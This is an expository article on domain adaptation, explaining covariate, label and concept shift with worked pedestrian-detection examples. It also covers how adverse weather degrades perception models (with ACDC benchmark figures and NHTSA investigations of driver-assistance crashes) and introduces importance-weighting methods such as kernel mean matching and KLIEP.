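# Domain adaptation under covariate shift and label shift

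## Source and target distributions and how they can differ

Domain adaptation deals with machine learning models that are trained on data from one setting and used in another. Each setting, or domain, is a probability distribution over pairs of an input x and a label y. The source domain supplies the labelled training data, and the target domain is where the model has to work. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, illustrate the problem with two hospitals. A classifier learns to predict heart disease from age and cholesterol level using patients in Budapest, and then has to classify patients in Long Beach, California. The Long Beach patients are older on average, so the boundary learned in Budapest classifies them poorly. The same problem arises when engineers train a vehicle's perception model on clear-weather images and the vehicle then drives into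 fog, rain, snow or darkness.

The usual version of the problem supplies two datasets. One holds labelled pairs (x, y) from the source distribution p_S(x, y). The other holds only inputs from the target distribution p_T(x), because inputs are cheap (a camera collects foggy images by driving through fog) while labels need a person to go through the images. From these the learner has to produce one model h with a small target loss:

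L_T(h) = average of ℓ(h(x), y) over pairs (x, y) drawn from p_T(x, y)

Here ℓ is the penalty for a single prediction, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The source loss L_S(h) is the same average under p_S. Ordinary training reduces an estimate of L_S, but this does not guarantee that L_T also falls. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) calls the difference L_T − L_S the adaptation error and notes that models fitted to the source alone are often biased. The two domains must also share one set of labels, as MIT's lecture notes *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) point out, because there are no labelled target examples to introduce a new class.

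Source-only training uses only the labelled source data. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains on the labelled source data and the unlabelled target inputs. Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on the unlabelled inputs it receives during use.

Many perception models label every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The standard score for this task is mean intersection over union (mIoU) rather than a loss. For each class, the intersection is the number of pixels that belong to the class in both the prediction and the truth, and the union is the number that belong to it in at least one of them. The mIoU is the ratio of intersection to union, averaged over the classes. If a pedestrian covers 100 pixels and the model marks 80, of which 60 are right, the intersection is 60, the union is 120 and the score for that class is 0.5. The averaging gives small classes the same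 weight as large ones. If pedestrians cover 1% of the image, a model that never marks a pedestrian still gets 99% of pixels right, but its mIoU over pedestrians and background is just under 0.5.

### The two factorisations and the kinds of shift

Any joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into a product in two equivalent ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The joint distribution of inputs and labels can be factored as P(X)P(Y|X), which corresponds to drawing an input and then its label, or as P(Y)P(X|Y), which corresponds to drawing a class and then an example of it. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) classify types of shift by which of these four distributions change and which stay the same. Something must stay the same, or the source data would provide no information about the target.

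A small example with made-up numbers shows what each kind of shift does. Suppose a detector reduces each image region to a binary cue x, with x = 1 if the detector finds an upright, person-like outline. The label is y = 1 if the region contains a pedestrian. In the source domain, p(y=1) = 0.2, and x = 1 for 90% of regions with a pedestrian and 10% of those without, so x = 1 for 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of all regions. The posterior, which is the probability of the label given the input, is p(y=1|x=1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69 when the cue is present and p(y=1|x=0) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 0.027 when it is absent.

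**Label shift** is a change in the class proportions p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. Suppose the detector is moved to a suburban road where only 5% of regions contain a pedestrian. Pedestrians and lamp posts look the same as before, so the cue keeps its rates of 0.9 and 0.1. But the posterior falls to 0.045 / 0.14 = 0.32, and about two alarms in three are now false. González and colleagues remark that p(y|x) changes under label shift, although at first glance it seems safe because the classes keep their meaning. The MIT notes give the general formula, which multiplies each source posterior by p_T(y)/p_S(y) and rescales the results to sum to one. Here 0.69 × 0.25 and 0.31 × 1.19 give 0.17 and 0.37, which rescale to 0.32 and 0.68.

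**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of the inputs (or covariates), p(x), while p(y|x) stays the same. Suppose the cue fires in 18% of regions instead of 26%, but the probability of a pedestrian is still 0.69 when it fires and 0.027 when it doesn't. The share of pedestrians then falls to 0.18 × 0.69 + 0.82 × 0.027 ≈ 0.15, and the rate at which the cue fires for pedestrians falls from 0.90 to 0.85. So covariate shift usually changes p(y) and p(x|y) as well. González and colleagues also require p(x|y) to change, to distinguish covariate shift from label shift. Without that requirement, a change can be both. For example, if the classes never share an input value, changing the class proportions leaves both p(x|y) and p(y|x) the same.

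Amos Storkey's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, gives a natural example of covariate shift. A model predicts lung cancer in five years' time from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how people smoke but not the risk that goes with a given habit. Covariate shift suits cases like this, where the model predicts an effect from its cause. Label shift suits predictions of a cause from its effect. In pedestrian detection, for example, the pedestrian causes the outline in the image, so it is more natural to start from p(y) and p(x|y).

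**Class-conditional shift** is a change in p(x|y), meaning that members of a class look different. Suppose fog hides outlines, so that the cue fires for only half of the pedestrians, and everything else stays as in the source. Both posteriors change. When the cue fires, the probability of a pedestrian is now 0.10 / 0.18 = 0.56. When it does not fire, the probability rises from about 1 in 37 to 0.10 / 0.82, or about 1 in 8. Many of the missed pedestrians are in regions where the cue does not fire.

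**Concept shift** is a change in p(y|x), so that the same input has different label probabilities in the two domains. It is easiest to see when p(x) stays fixed. For example, if annotators count a person on a scooter as a pedestrian in the target domain but not in the source, identical images carry different labels. Strictly, label shift and fog also produce concept shift in the example, because they change p(y|x). Under label shift, however, that change follows a known formula in which only the class proportions need to be estimated. Concept shift in general has no such formula, and Kouw and Loog leave it out of their review because correcting it requires labelled data from both domains.

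Real shifts usually change more than one factor. At night, for example, there are fewer pedestrians and they are harder to see. **Relaxed label shift** covers such cases by letting p(y) change freely and p(x|y) change to a limited degree. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) studies a similar setting called "generalized target shift", in which p(y) changes and p(x|y) changes under constraints.

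Terminology varies between papers. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and global drift. "Conditional shift" has two meanings. In *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* it is a change in p(x|y) with p(y) fixed, while Kouw and Loog list it as another name for concept shift, a change in p(y|x). "Concept shift" also varies in meaning. A popular taxonomy by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, as described by Tasche (2022) in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, applies the term both to a change in p(y|x) with p(x) fixed and to a change in p(x|y) with p(y) fixed. The fog in the pedestrian example would be a concept shift under that taxonomy.

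### The kind of shift depends on what counts as the input

Researchers also classify the same physical event differently. González and colleagues give a change in a camera's lighting as an example of covariate shift, because the objects keep their proportions and only the measurements change. Storkey classifies a camera's move from a well-lit to a badly lit place as "domain shift". In his model, the label depends in a fixed way on an underlying description x₀ of the scene, but the camera records only x = f(x₀), and f changes between domains. If f is a simple brightness curve, one can estimate and undo it.

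Specifying x resolves much of the disagreement. Suppose the detector records both the cue and whether the image looks hazy. Suppose also that 10% of source images and 90% of target images are hazy, pedestrians fill 20% of regions in all weathers, and the cue behaves as above in clear air and in fog. When the cue fires, the posterior is 0.69 in clear air and 0.56 in haze, in both domains. Only the share of hazy images differs between the domains, which is covariate shift. If the detector does not record haze, the posterior given a firing cue averages over clear and hazy images, so it is 0.68 in the source and 0.57 in the target. Omitting haze from x thus turns the covariate shift into a class-conditional shift without any change to the weather or the pedestrians.

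Tasche proves a general result: if the source covers all inputs the target can produce, a reduced input preserves covariate shift if and only if it is statistically sufficient, meaning that under the source it retains all the information the full input carried about the label. In his example, the two classes follow bell curves centred at 0 and 1.5, and the target inputs are centred at 2.5. Reducing the input to whether it exceeds a threshold gives a wrong estimate of the target's class proportions, wherever the threshold lies. Label shift survives any reduction of the input, because if p(x|y) is the same in both domains, so is the distribution of any function of x within each class.

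This matters because neural networks routinely reduce their inputs. The encoder is the part of a network that turns an input x into a list of features z = g(x), called the representation. A later part predicts y from z. A researcher may have good reason to assume covariate shift for whole images, but the assumption can still fail for the features.

### Why unlabelled target data cannot settle the matter

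Target inputs alone cannot always show which kind of shift has occurred, as an extreme case illustrates. Suppose the cue fires in 18% of regions in each of two targets, but y = 1 exactly when it fires in the first target and exactly when it does not fire in the second. The unlabelled data from the two targets are then statistically identical, but every prediction that is right in one is wrong in the other. Any fixed classifier's two error rates therefore add up to 1, so no learner without target labels can guarantee better than 50% accuracy on both.

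Milder versions of the problem are realistic, even though nobody expects pedestrian labels to flip. The table compares the source with three targets in which the cue fires at the same rate. The last column gives the error rate of a detector that reports a pedestrian whenever the cue fires.

| Domain | p(x=1) | p(y=1) | p(x=1∣y=1) | p(y=1∣x=1) | p(y=1∣x=0) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
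| Source | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.027 | 0.10 |
| Covariate shift | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.027 | 0.08 |
| Label shift | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.012 | 0.10 |
| Fog | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

An engineer with the labelled source data and unlimited unlabelled target images can tell only that the cue appears less often in the target images. The cause may be fewer pedestrians or fog that hides them. The probability that a pedestrian is present when the cue is absent differs tenfold between these two explanations.

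Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) state in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with perfect knowledge of p_S(x, y) and p_T(x), one can determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions about the shift single out one p_T(y|x). Covariate shift does so by assuming that p_T(y|x) equals p_S(y|x), as long as the source covers the target's inputs. Label shift does so through the class proportions. In their example, the inputs of each of two classes follow a bell curve, and the source and target mix the two curves in different proportions. The source data and target inputs fit either assumption, but the two assumptions imply different error rates for every classifier, so a method that estimates the error correctly under one is wrong under the other.

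Unlabelled data can still rule out some explanations. Under label shift, the cue must fire in between 10% and 90% of regions, because its chance of firing in any one region is either 10% or 90%. A firing rate of 5% would therefore rule out label shift. No firing rate would rule out covariate shift, which is compatible with any p_T(x) that the source covers. Where both assumptions fit the data, *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) finds it impossible to tell them apart from data alone. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) reports that the two assumptions tend to lead to conspicuously different estimates.

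A weak assumption is not enough either. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) examine three assumptions in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*: that the two input distributions are similar, that some classifier in the chosen family has low error on both domains, and that p(y|x) is the same in both (covariate shift). They prove that covariate shift cannot make up for the absence of either of the other two. They also construct pairs of tasks that look the same to the learner, where reweighting the source examples to resemble the target greatly improves the result in one task and badly worsens it in the other.

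He, Yang and Wang (2022), in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift*, test corrections for different kinds of shift in a small synthetic experiment. The task is to predict people's health from their wealth across a whole society, using training data from a hospital where sick people and rich people are overrepresented. Both the inputs and the labels are therefore biased. On a loss where lower is better, a model trained on labelled target data scored 0.600 and a source-only model scored 0.765. Correcting for covariate shift gave 0.771 and correcting for label shift gave 0.773, both slightly worse than no correction. He and colleagues' own method, which assumes that the two biases multiply, scored 0.626. The experiment shows that a sound correction can fail to help when applied to the wrong kind of shift. It is not evidence that their method is better in general, because they designed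 the data to satisfy its assumption and break the others. They also argue that the choice of assumption matters less when the input almost determines the label, as in digit recognition, than in uncertain tasks such as guessing age from a photograph. Thick fog makes identifying a pedestrian in an image somewhat more like the uncertain tasks.

Unlabelled target data can still be useful. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports that a learner provably cannot solve some problems without it, but that the amount required can be prohibitively large even under strong assumptions. Choosing which assumption to make requires other information, such as knowledge of how the data arose or a few target labels. Storkey thinks a practitioner would usually be negligent to use a model without first obtaining some labels from the new environment, and that even a handful are very informative about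 the shift.

### Overlap and KL divergence

Several of these results require overlap, which means that every input that can occur in the target also has positive probability in the source. The binary cue satisfies this condition in all the cases above, since both of its values occur in the source, but whole images may not. If the training set contains only clear days, no image in it resembles a street in dense fog. The source data then provide no direct evidence about p(y|x) for such images, even if we assume that p(y|x) is the same in both domains.

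Overlap is a yes-or-no condition. A common measure of how far two distributions differ is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL[p|q] = average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over x drawn from p

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and the order of its arguments matters. For the cue's firing rates of 0.18 in the target and 0.26 in the source, KL[target|source] is 0.018 with natural logarithms, and KL[source|target] is 0.020. The bound on target loss uses KL[target|source], which some papers call the reverse KL. KL[target|source] is infinite if the target gives positive probability to a set of inputs to which the source gives none.

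The divergence between the joint distributions splits in the same way as the distributions themselves:

KL[p_T(x, y)|p_S(x, y)] = KL[p_T(x)|p_S(x)] + average over p_T(x) of KL[p_T(y|x)|p_S(y|x)]

Unlabelled data are enough to estimate only the input term of the divergence, which is 0.018 for all three targets in the table. The full divergence is 0.018 under covariate shift, where p(y|x) is unchanged, 0.037 under label shift, and 0.102 in fog. More than four fifths of the divergence in fog therefore comes from a change in p(y|x), which cannot be detected without target labels.

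## Why fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade perception models

In the pedestrian example, fog hid some of the outlines that the detector relied on, so its probabilities were no longer right. Real fog does this by scattering light. Water droplets deflect part of the light travelling from an object to the camera, which dims the object. They also deflect daylight from elsewhere into the camera, which lays a pale veil over the scene. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, add artificial fog to clear photographs with the standard model of these two effects:

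I = R·t + L(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

Here I is the brightness that reaches the camera at a pixel, R is the brightness that would reach it in clear air, and L is the brightness of the fog itself. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that gets through. It depends on the distance d to the object and on the attenuation coefficient β, which is larger in thicker fog.

Visibility is the distance d at which t = exp(−βd) falls to 5%, which works out to 2.996/β. Fog is defined as visibility below 1 km, so β is at least 0.003 per metre. *SynFog* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2024) simulates values up to 0.02 per metre, which gives a visibility of 150 m and counts as dense fog under the Chinese national standard. At that density, 37% of the light from an object 50 m away reaches the camera, compared with 14% from 100 m and 5% from 150 m.

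The veil adds equal brightness to two surfaces at the same distance, so the contrast between them depends only on the light that gets through and shrinks in proportion to t. Suppose a pedestrian's coat and the wall behind it differ by 77 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. If we ignore the camera's own brightness adjustments, the difference in this fog is 63 levels at 10 m, 28 at 50 m, 10 at 100 m and 4 at 150 m. Fog therefore fades an image unevenly, leaving near objects almost normal while distant ones merge into the background.

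The fog model assumes uniform fog and a single value of the atmospheric light L for the whole image, which restricts it to daytime. At night, every street lamp and headlight brightens the fog around it. Xie and colleagues therefore simulate the paths that light takes through the fog, and add the noise of a real camera sensor.

Raindrops on the lens or windscreen blur and distort whatever is behind them, falling drops leave streaks, and distant rain forms a veil like thin fog. Wet roads reflect headlights and vehicles, so shapes appear where there are no objects. Falling snow hides small patches of the scene, and lying snow covers lane markings and kerbs.

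Darkness degrades images mainly by reducing the number of photons each pixel collects. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies randomly by about √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio is also about √N. With a hundredth of the light, that ratio falls to a tenth of its value. The camera can lengthen its exposure, which blurs moving objects, or amplify the signal, which amplifies the noise as well. Oncoming headlights can also saturate parts of the image.

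Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses, so it works in the dark. In fog, however, the light is weakened on the way out and again on the way back. The fraction that survives the round trip to an object at distance d is exp(−2βd). If β is also 0.02 at the laser's wavelength, that is 14% at 50 m and 2% at 100 m. Droplets also reflect some of the pulse back, which can produce false points close to the sensor. Snowflakes produce similar false points, scattered through empty air.

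### From the image to the prediction

Weather also disrupts the network's internal computations. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which keep features on a constant scale. For each channel (one kind of feature, such as the response to vertical edges), the layer subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ. Batch normalisation, the usual type in convolutional networks, computes μ and σ from the source images during training and stores them. The model then applies these stored values to every image after training, including foggy ones.

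Suppose a channel responds to edges, and its normalised responses in clear weather follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A later unit that activates when the response exceeds 1 will then activate at 16% of positions. For objects 50 m away in the fog above, every response shrinks to 37% of its size, but the layer still divides by the clear-weather σ. Only responses that were originally above 2.7 now exceed the threshold, so the unit activates at 0.3% of positions. In a channel that responds to overall brightness, the veil instead raises the mean, and a unit that depends on it may activate almost everywhere.

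Some test-time methods recompute μ and σ on foggy images, which restores the average scale. This cannot restore the scale at every distance, because the layer applies one μ and one σ to the whole channel, while t falls from 0.82 at 10 m to 0.14 at 100 m. Many transformer networks instead use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from each input, so they do not rely on statistics stored during training. Fog still weakens the edges in their input.

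Fine texture is especially vulnerable because its contrast is already low. A network may distinguish asphalt from paving partly by a pattern that varies by five brightness levels. At 50 m in the same fog, the pattern varies by less than two levels, which sensor noise can easily hide. Snow covers the pattern at any distance, so a network that learned to identify the pavement by its texture has to rely on shape and position instead.

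The model's confidence also becomes unreliable. The last layer usually turns a score s_k for each class into a probability with the softmax function, exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_j). A large gap between the top score and the others gives a probability near 1, even if the input resembles nothing in the training data. Training pushes these probabilities towards the right values on source images but does not constrain the scores for images unlike them. The probability can be wrong even when the input is familiar, as in the pedestrian example, where fog hid the cue.

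### Accuracy lost without adaptation

To measure the combined effect on real roads, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) collected the *ACDC* dataset in Switzerland, with 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow and 1,006 of night-time driving. Each recording contains only one of the four conditions, and they kept only the stretches where it was intense. They also drove every route in clear daytime weather and used GPS to match each of these images to a clear view of the same place.

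The clear views let annotators label regions that nobody could recognise in the bad-weather image. They first labelled the bad-weather image on its own, leaving out any pixel they could not assign to a class with certainty. They then used the clear view and the surrounding video to fill the gaps and correct mistakes. This took 3.3 hours per image on average, or more than 13,000 hours in total, which helps explain why labelled bad-weather data are scarce.

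The table shows mIoU in per cent on the ACDC test images for four networks. The first number in each cell is for a source-only model trained on Cityscapes, a standard set of clear-weather street images with the same 19 classes. The second is for the same kind of network trained on labelled ACDC images from all four conditions.

| Network | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
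| DeepLabv2 | 33.5 → 54.5 | 30.1 → 45.3 | 44.5 → 59.3 | 40.2 → 57.1 | 38.0 → 55.3 |
| RefineNet | 46.4 → 65.7 | 29.0 → 55.5 | 52.6 → 68.7 | 43.3 → 65.9 | 43.7 → 65.3 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 45.7 → 69.1 | 25.0 → 60.9 | 50.0 → 74.1 | 42.0 → 69.6 | 41.6 → 70.0 |
| HRNet | 38.4 → 74.7 | 20.6 → 65.3 | 44.8 → 77.7 | 35.1 → 76.3 | 35.3 → 75.0 |

Night is the hardest condition for every network, with or without target labels. HRNet scores 80.4% on Cityscapes. When trained only on Cityscapes, it scores 45 points lower on ACDC, and training on ACDC labels recovers about 40 of those points. Of the four networks, HRNet is the best with target labels and the worst without them, so a ranking on one domain is a poor guide to the other. Sakaridis and colleagues suspected that HRNet had overfitted to Cityscapes. When they trained it on both datasets together, it scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC. One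 network can therefore handle both domains, and the source-only model does poorly on ACDC because it lacks suitable training data.

Even a small amount of labelled data from adverse conditions helps. DeepLabv2's score rises from 38.0% to 47.1% with 100 labelled ACDC images, just over half the gain it makes with all 1,600 training images.

Weather accounts for only part of the drop. Cityscapes and ACDC also differ in their cameras and locations, and the ACDC camera sat behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it at night. In the same study, a DeepLabv3+ model trained only on ACDC's foggy images scored 40.7% at night, against 25.0% for the model trained on Cityscapes. The foggy images were all taken in daytime, so training on dark scenes cannot explain the difference of almost 16 points. Some of it may come from learning to handle low contrast, and some from training on images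 from the same camera and similar Swiss streets. Training on night images raised the score to 59.2%.

The absolute numbers also come from 2021 networks. Later models are often pretrained on much larger and more varied image collections, which probably include some bad weather, so they should lose less accuracy in these conditions. The table is better evidence of which conditions are hard and how much target labels can help than of how accurate a current vehicle is.

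ACDC also includes a test of confidence, which rewards high confidence on pixels that annotators could recognise in the bad-weather image and low confidence on those they could not. Across all conditions, DeepLabv3+ scored 67.8% with its softmax confidence and 70.0% when Sakaridis and colleagues set its confidence to 100% everywhere. With a perfect map of the unrecognisable pixels, it would have scored 73.3%. The test is strict, because it also penalises modest confidence in a correct prediction. But these networks had trained on labelled bad-weather images, so domain shift alone does not explain the weakness of softmax confidence.

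### How weather mixes the kinds of shift

Bad weather changes all four distributions used to classify shifts. Overlap between the source and target distributions fails for whole images of dense fog, so the change in p(x) is more than some inputs becoming more common.

Asking whether p(y|x) has changed makes sense only for inputs that occur in both domains, such as small image patches. A smooth grey patch in a clear image is nearly always sky, road or wall, but in fog it may contain a distant car. The lost detail makes the patch's label less certain, so p(y|x) changes. ACDC's two rounds of labelling are direct evidence of this uncertainty. Annotators could label some pixels only after seeing the clear view, because the bad-weather image did not contain enough information for a person to be sure.

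Snow clearly changes p(x|y), since a snow-covered pavement looks very different from a bare one and much like a snow-covered road. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate DeepLabv3+ model for each condition, and the snow model had the lowest IoU for pavements, at 70.9%, compared with 75.9% to 77.4% in the other conditions. They attribute this to confusion between pavements and roads. The model was trained on labelled examples of snow, so the similarity causes difficulty even after supervised training.

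The class proportions p(y) probably change as well, since fewer people cycle in heavy snow. ACDC cannot be used to measure this change, because its scenes were selected for complexity and variety, not to be a representative sample of traffic. The label-shift formula alone would not correct for the change in proportions, because snow also changes how cyclists and their surroundings look.

A correction that assumes pure covariate shift or pure label shift therefore solves only part of the problem. Relaxed label shift describes the problem better, but it assumes that the appearance of each class changes only to a limited degree, which is doubtful for distant objects in dense fog.

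### What training can repair and what the sensor has lost

Adaptation can correct a model that misreads the information in an image. It cannot supply information that never reached the sensor. The fog model shows where the boundary lies. If t and L are known, solving the equation for R recovers the clear image:

R = (I − L(1 − t)) / t

Without noise or rounding, fog would destroy no information as long as t was above zero, and a network could learn to undo the fading or to recognise faded objects directly. But real images contain noise, and dividing by t magnifies it along with the scene, by a factor of 2.7 at 50 m, 7.4 at 100 m and 20 at 150 m. If the noise is two brightness levels, restoring the 77-level difference between coat and wall at 150 m also raises the noise to 40 levels. When Xie and colleagues stretched the contrast of a real photograph, the noise was stronger where the fog was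 denser.

The loss depends on an object's size as well as its distance. A network can suppress noise by averaging over many pixels, so it may still find a lorry at a distance where a pedestrian's limbs are no longer visible. In ACDC, the models trained for a single condition scored 53.5% IoU on people in fog, 67.4% at night, 70.8% in rain and 78.2% in snow. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that people are hardest to segment in fog because it reduces contrast and distant people already cover few pixels. The four test sets also show different scenes, which may contribute to the gap.

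Defogging an image before analysing it does not overcome this limit, because no processing of the image can add information about the scene. In their earlier study of artificial fog, Sakaridis and colleagues found that defogging brought only a marginal improvement. This is to be expected if a network trained on foggy images can already use most of what defogging would reveal.

The losses for sky and buildings seem to be among the easiest to repair. Training DeepLabv2 with target labels raises its IoU from 44.2% to 92.5% for sky and from 51.1% to 80.8% for buildings, so the source-only model was evidently misclassifying large regions that remained recognisable. For people, IoU rises only from 43.1% to 51.1%, but HRNet reaches 75.5% on the same test images, so much of DeepLabv2's remaining error comes from the network rather than the sensor. The accuracy of a model trained on target labels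 is therefore a minimum for what is possible, which a better model may exceed.

When the information is missing from the sensor data, the remedies lie outside the perception model. The vehicle can carry another sensor, such as radar, whose longer waves pass through fog with little loss. It can also slow down, hand control to a driver or stay off the road, as some operators' weather limits require. All of these options except the extra sensor require the vehicle, or the people responsible for it, to recognise that visibility is too poor.

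### Crashes in poor visibility

Two fatal crashes in 2024 involved Ford's BlueCruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that in both cases a Mustang Mach-E was travelling at over 70 mph at night when it hit a stationary vehicle. The limitations NHTSA lists include poor illumination and false detections of distant stationary objects at high speed, according to IoT World Today's article *NHTSA Expands Investigation Into Ford's BlueCruise Hands-Free Tech*.

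The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) concluded that the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and night was likely more than the cars' collision-avoidance systems could handle, and that the drivers' overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes. Darkness was therefore one of several factors, and the findings do not show how the systems would have performed in the same situations by day.

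The investigation of Tesla bears more directly on reduced visibility. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates under a driver's supervision. It relies on cameras alone, as Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. In October 2024, after four crashes, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles, titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* describes such an analysis as a required step before the agency can seek a recall.

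By then NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, and was examining six more. Its closing summary of the first stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), concerns the "degradation detection system" that Tesla introduced when it dropped radar. This system is supposed to detect when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In some of them, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla itself concluded that a later update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes.

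The alleged defect is a failure to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver, which is related to the confidence problem in ACDC. The findings do not show what caused this failure inside the model. The model may have failed to recognise a vehicle ahead that was visible in the camera data, or the glare or dust may have hidden the vehicle completely. A crash rate also cannot be calculated from the nine crashes alone. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting, and it has since asked Tesla for the mileage driven with FSD each month.

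NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026) asks for evidence that could help separate these explanations. It requests the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla used to train and test the software that recognises poor visibility. NHTSA also wants all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The request defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that wipers and headlights may deal with general rain and darkness.

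Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including those about the radar document, the individual crashes and the alerts shown to drivers. The answer to the question about detection distances was still due on 12 August.

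## Reweighting source data when only the inputs shift

Suppose a company trains a perception model mainly on motorway images and uses it mainly in cities, always in clear weather. The training set includes city images, but too few. If p(y|x) is the same in both settings, giving each city image more weight during training makes up for the shortage. The right weight for an input x, called the importance weight, is the ratio of its target density to its source density, w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x).

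### The weighting identity

Written as a sum over all inputs and labels (an integral if the inputs are continuous), the target loss is

L_T(h) = Σ p_T(x) p_T(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y)

Under covariate shift, p_S(y|x) can replace p_T(y|x):

L_T(h) = Σ p_T(x) p_S(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y)

The last step multiplies and divides by p_S(x), which requires overlap:

L_T(h) = Σ p_S(x) p_S(y|x) w(x) ℓ(h(x), y) = average of w(x) ℓ(h(x), y) over pairs (x, y) drawn from p_S(x, y)

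Once w is known, labelled source data are enough to estimate this average, and training minimises the weighted loss instead of the ordinary one.

In the pedestrian example, the cue fires in 26% of source regions and 18% of target regions, so the weight is 0.18/0.26 = 0.69 when the cue fires and 0.82/0.74 = 1.11 when it does not. In the source, 8% of regions are false alarms and 2% are missed pedestrians. The weighted error rate is 0.08 × 0.69 + 0.02 × 1.11 = 0.078, which is correct under covariate shift. The fog example gives the same weights, but its true error rate is 0.18.

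### When weighting helps and when it costs accuracy

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) introduced this correction and showed that it matters when the model class is misspecified, meaning no model in the class describes p(y|x) exactly. Any model fitted from such a class makes errors on some inputs, and the weights determine which inputs those are.

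For example, suppose y = x² and x takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 in the source and 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 in the target. The straight line that fits the source best has a mean squared error of 0.49 in the target. Weighting the source points at x = 0, 1 and 2 by 0.22, 1 and 4.5 gives the line that fits the target best, with an error of 0.19.

A quadratic model would recover y = x² from either distribution, so it does not need weights. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3* of a short course on transfer learning, give the general argument for models trained by maximum likelihood. If some parameter value describes p(y|x) exactly, that value gives the highest expected log-likelihood at every x, and therefore under every distribution of x.

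When the model is correctly specified, weights only add noise to the fit, because they make it depend more heavily on some examples than on others. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, prove that for a correctly specified linear regression with constant noise variance, ordinary least squares has an expected target error at least as low as that of any fit in their weighted family.

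### Estimating the weights

Several methods estimate the ratio w = p_T/p_S directly, because estimating p_T and p_S separately and then dividing has two drawbacks. Feng and Tian point out that dividing by a small estimated density magnifies any error in the numerator, and that the ratio may be much simpler than either density. For instance, if two domains differ only in average brightness, w depends only on that quantity, however complicated the images are.

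One of them trains a classifier to distinguish the domains. It pools n_S source inputs with n_T target inputs, labels each with its domain, and learns c(x), the probability that x came from the target. Bayes' rule then gives the weight from the classifier's odds:

w(x) = (n_S/n_T) · c(x)/(1 − c(x))

With equal numbers of examples from both domains, c is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.26) = 0.41 for a region where the cue fires, and the odds 0.41/0.59 give the weight of 0.69 again. The method needs accurate probabilities as well as correct classifications. If c rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the classification stays the same but the weight rises from 99 to 999.

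**Kernel mean matching** assigns a weight w_i directly to each source example x_i. It chooses the weights so that the weighted average of some features Φ(x) over the source is as close as possible to their plain average over the target inputs x′_j:

minimise ‖(1/n_S) Σ w_i Φ(x_i) − (1/n_T) Σ Φ(x′_j)‖²

If Φ contained only x and x², many sets of weights would match the target averages. The method instead uses a kernel, a measure of similarity between two inputs, such as exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²). This kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, whose averages determine the distribution when the inputs lie in a bounded region. With unlimited data, only the true weights would match all these averages. The method also keeps each weight between zero and a fixed limit, and the average weight close to 1.

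The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (**KLIEP**), which Sugiyama and colleagues introduced in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* (2007), models the weight as a sum of simple non-negative functions, such as bell curves centred on target inputs. Multiplying the source density by the estimate ŵ should reproduce the target density, so the procedure minimises

KL[p_T|ŵ·p_S] = KL[p_T|p_S] − average of log ŵ(x) over p_T

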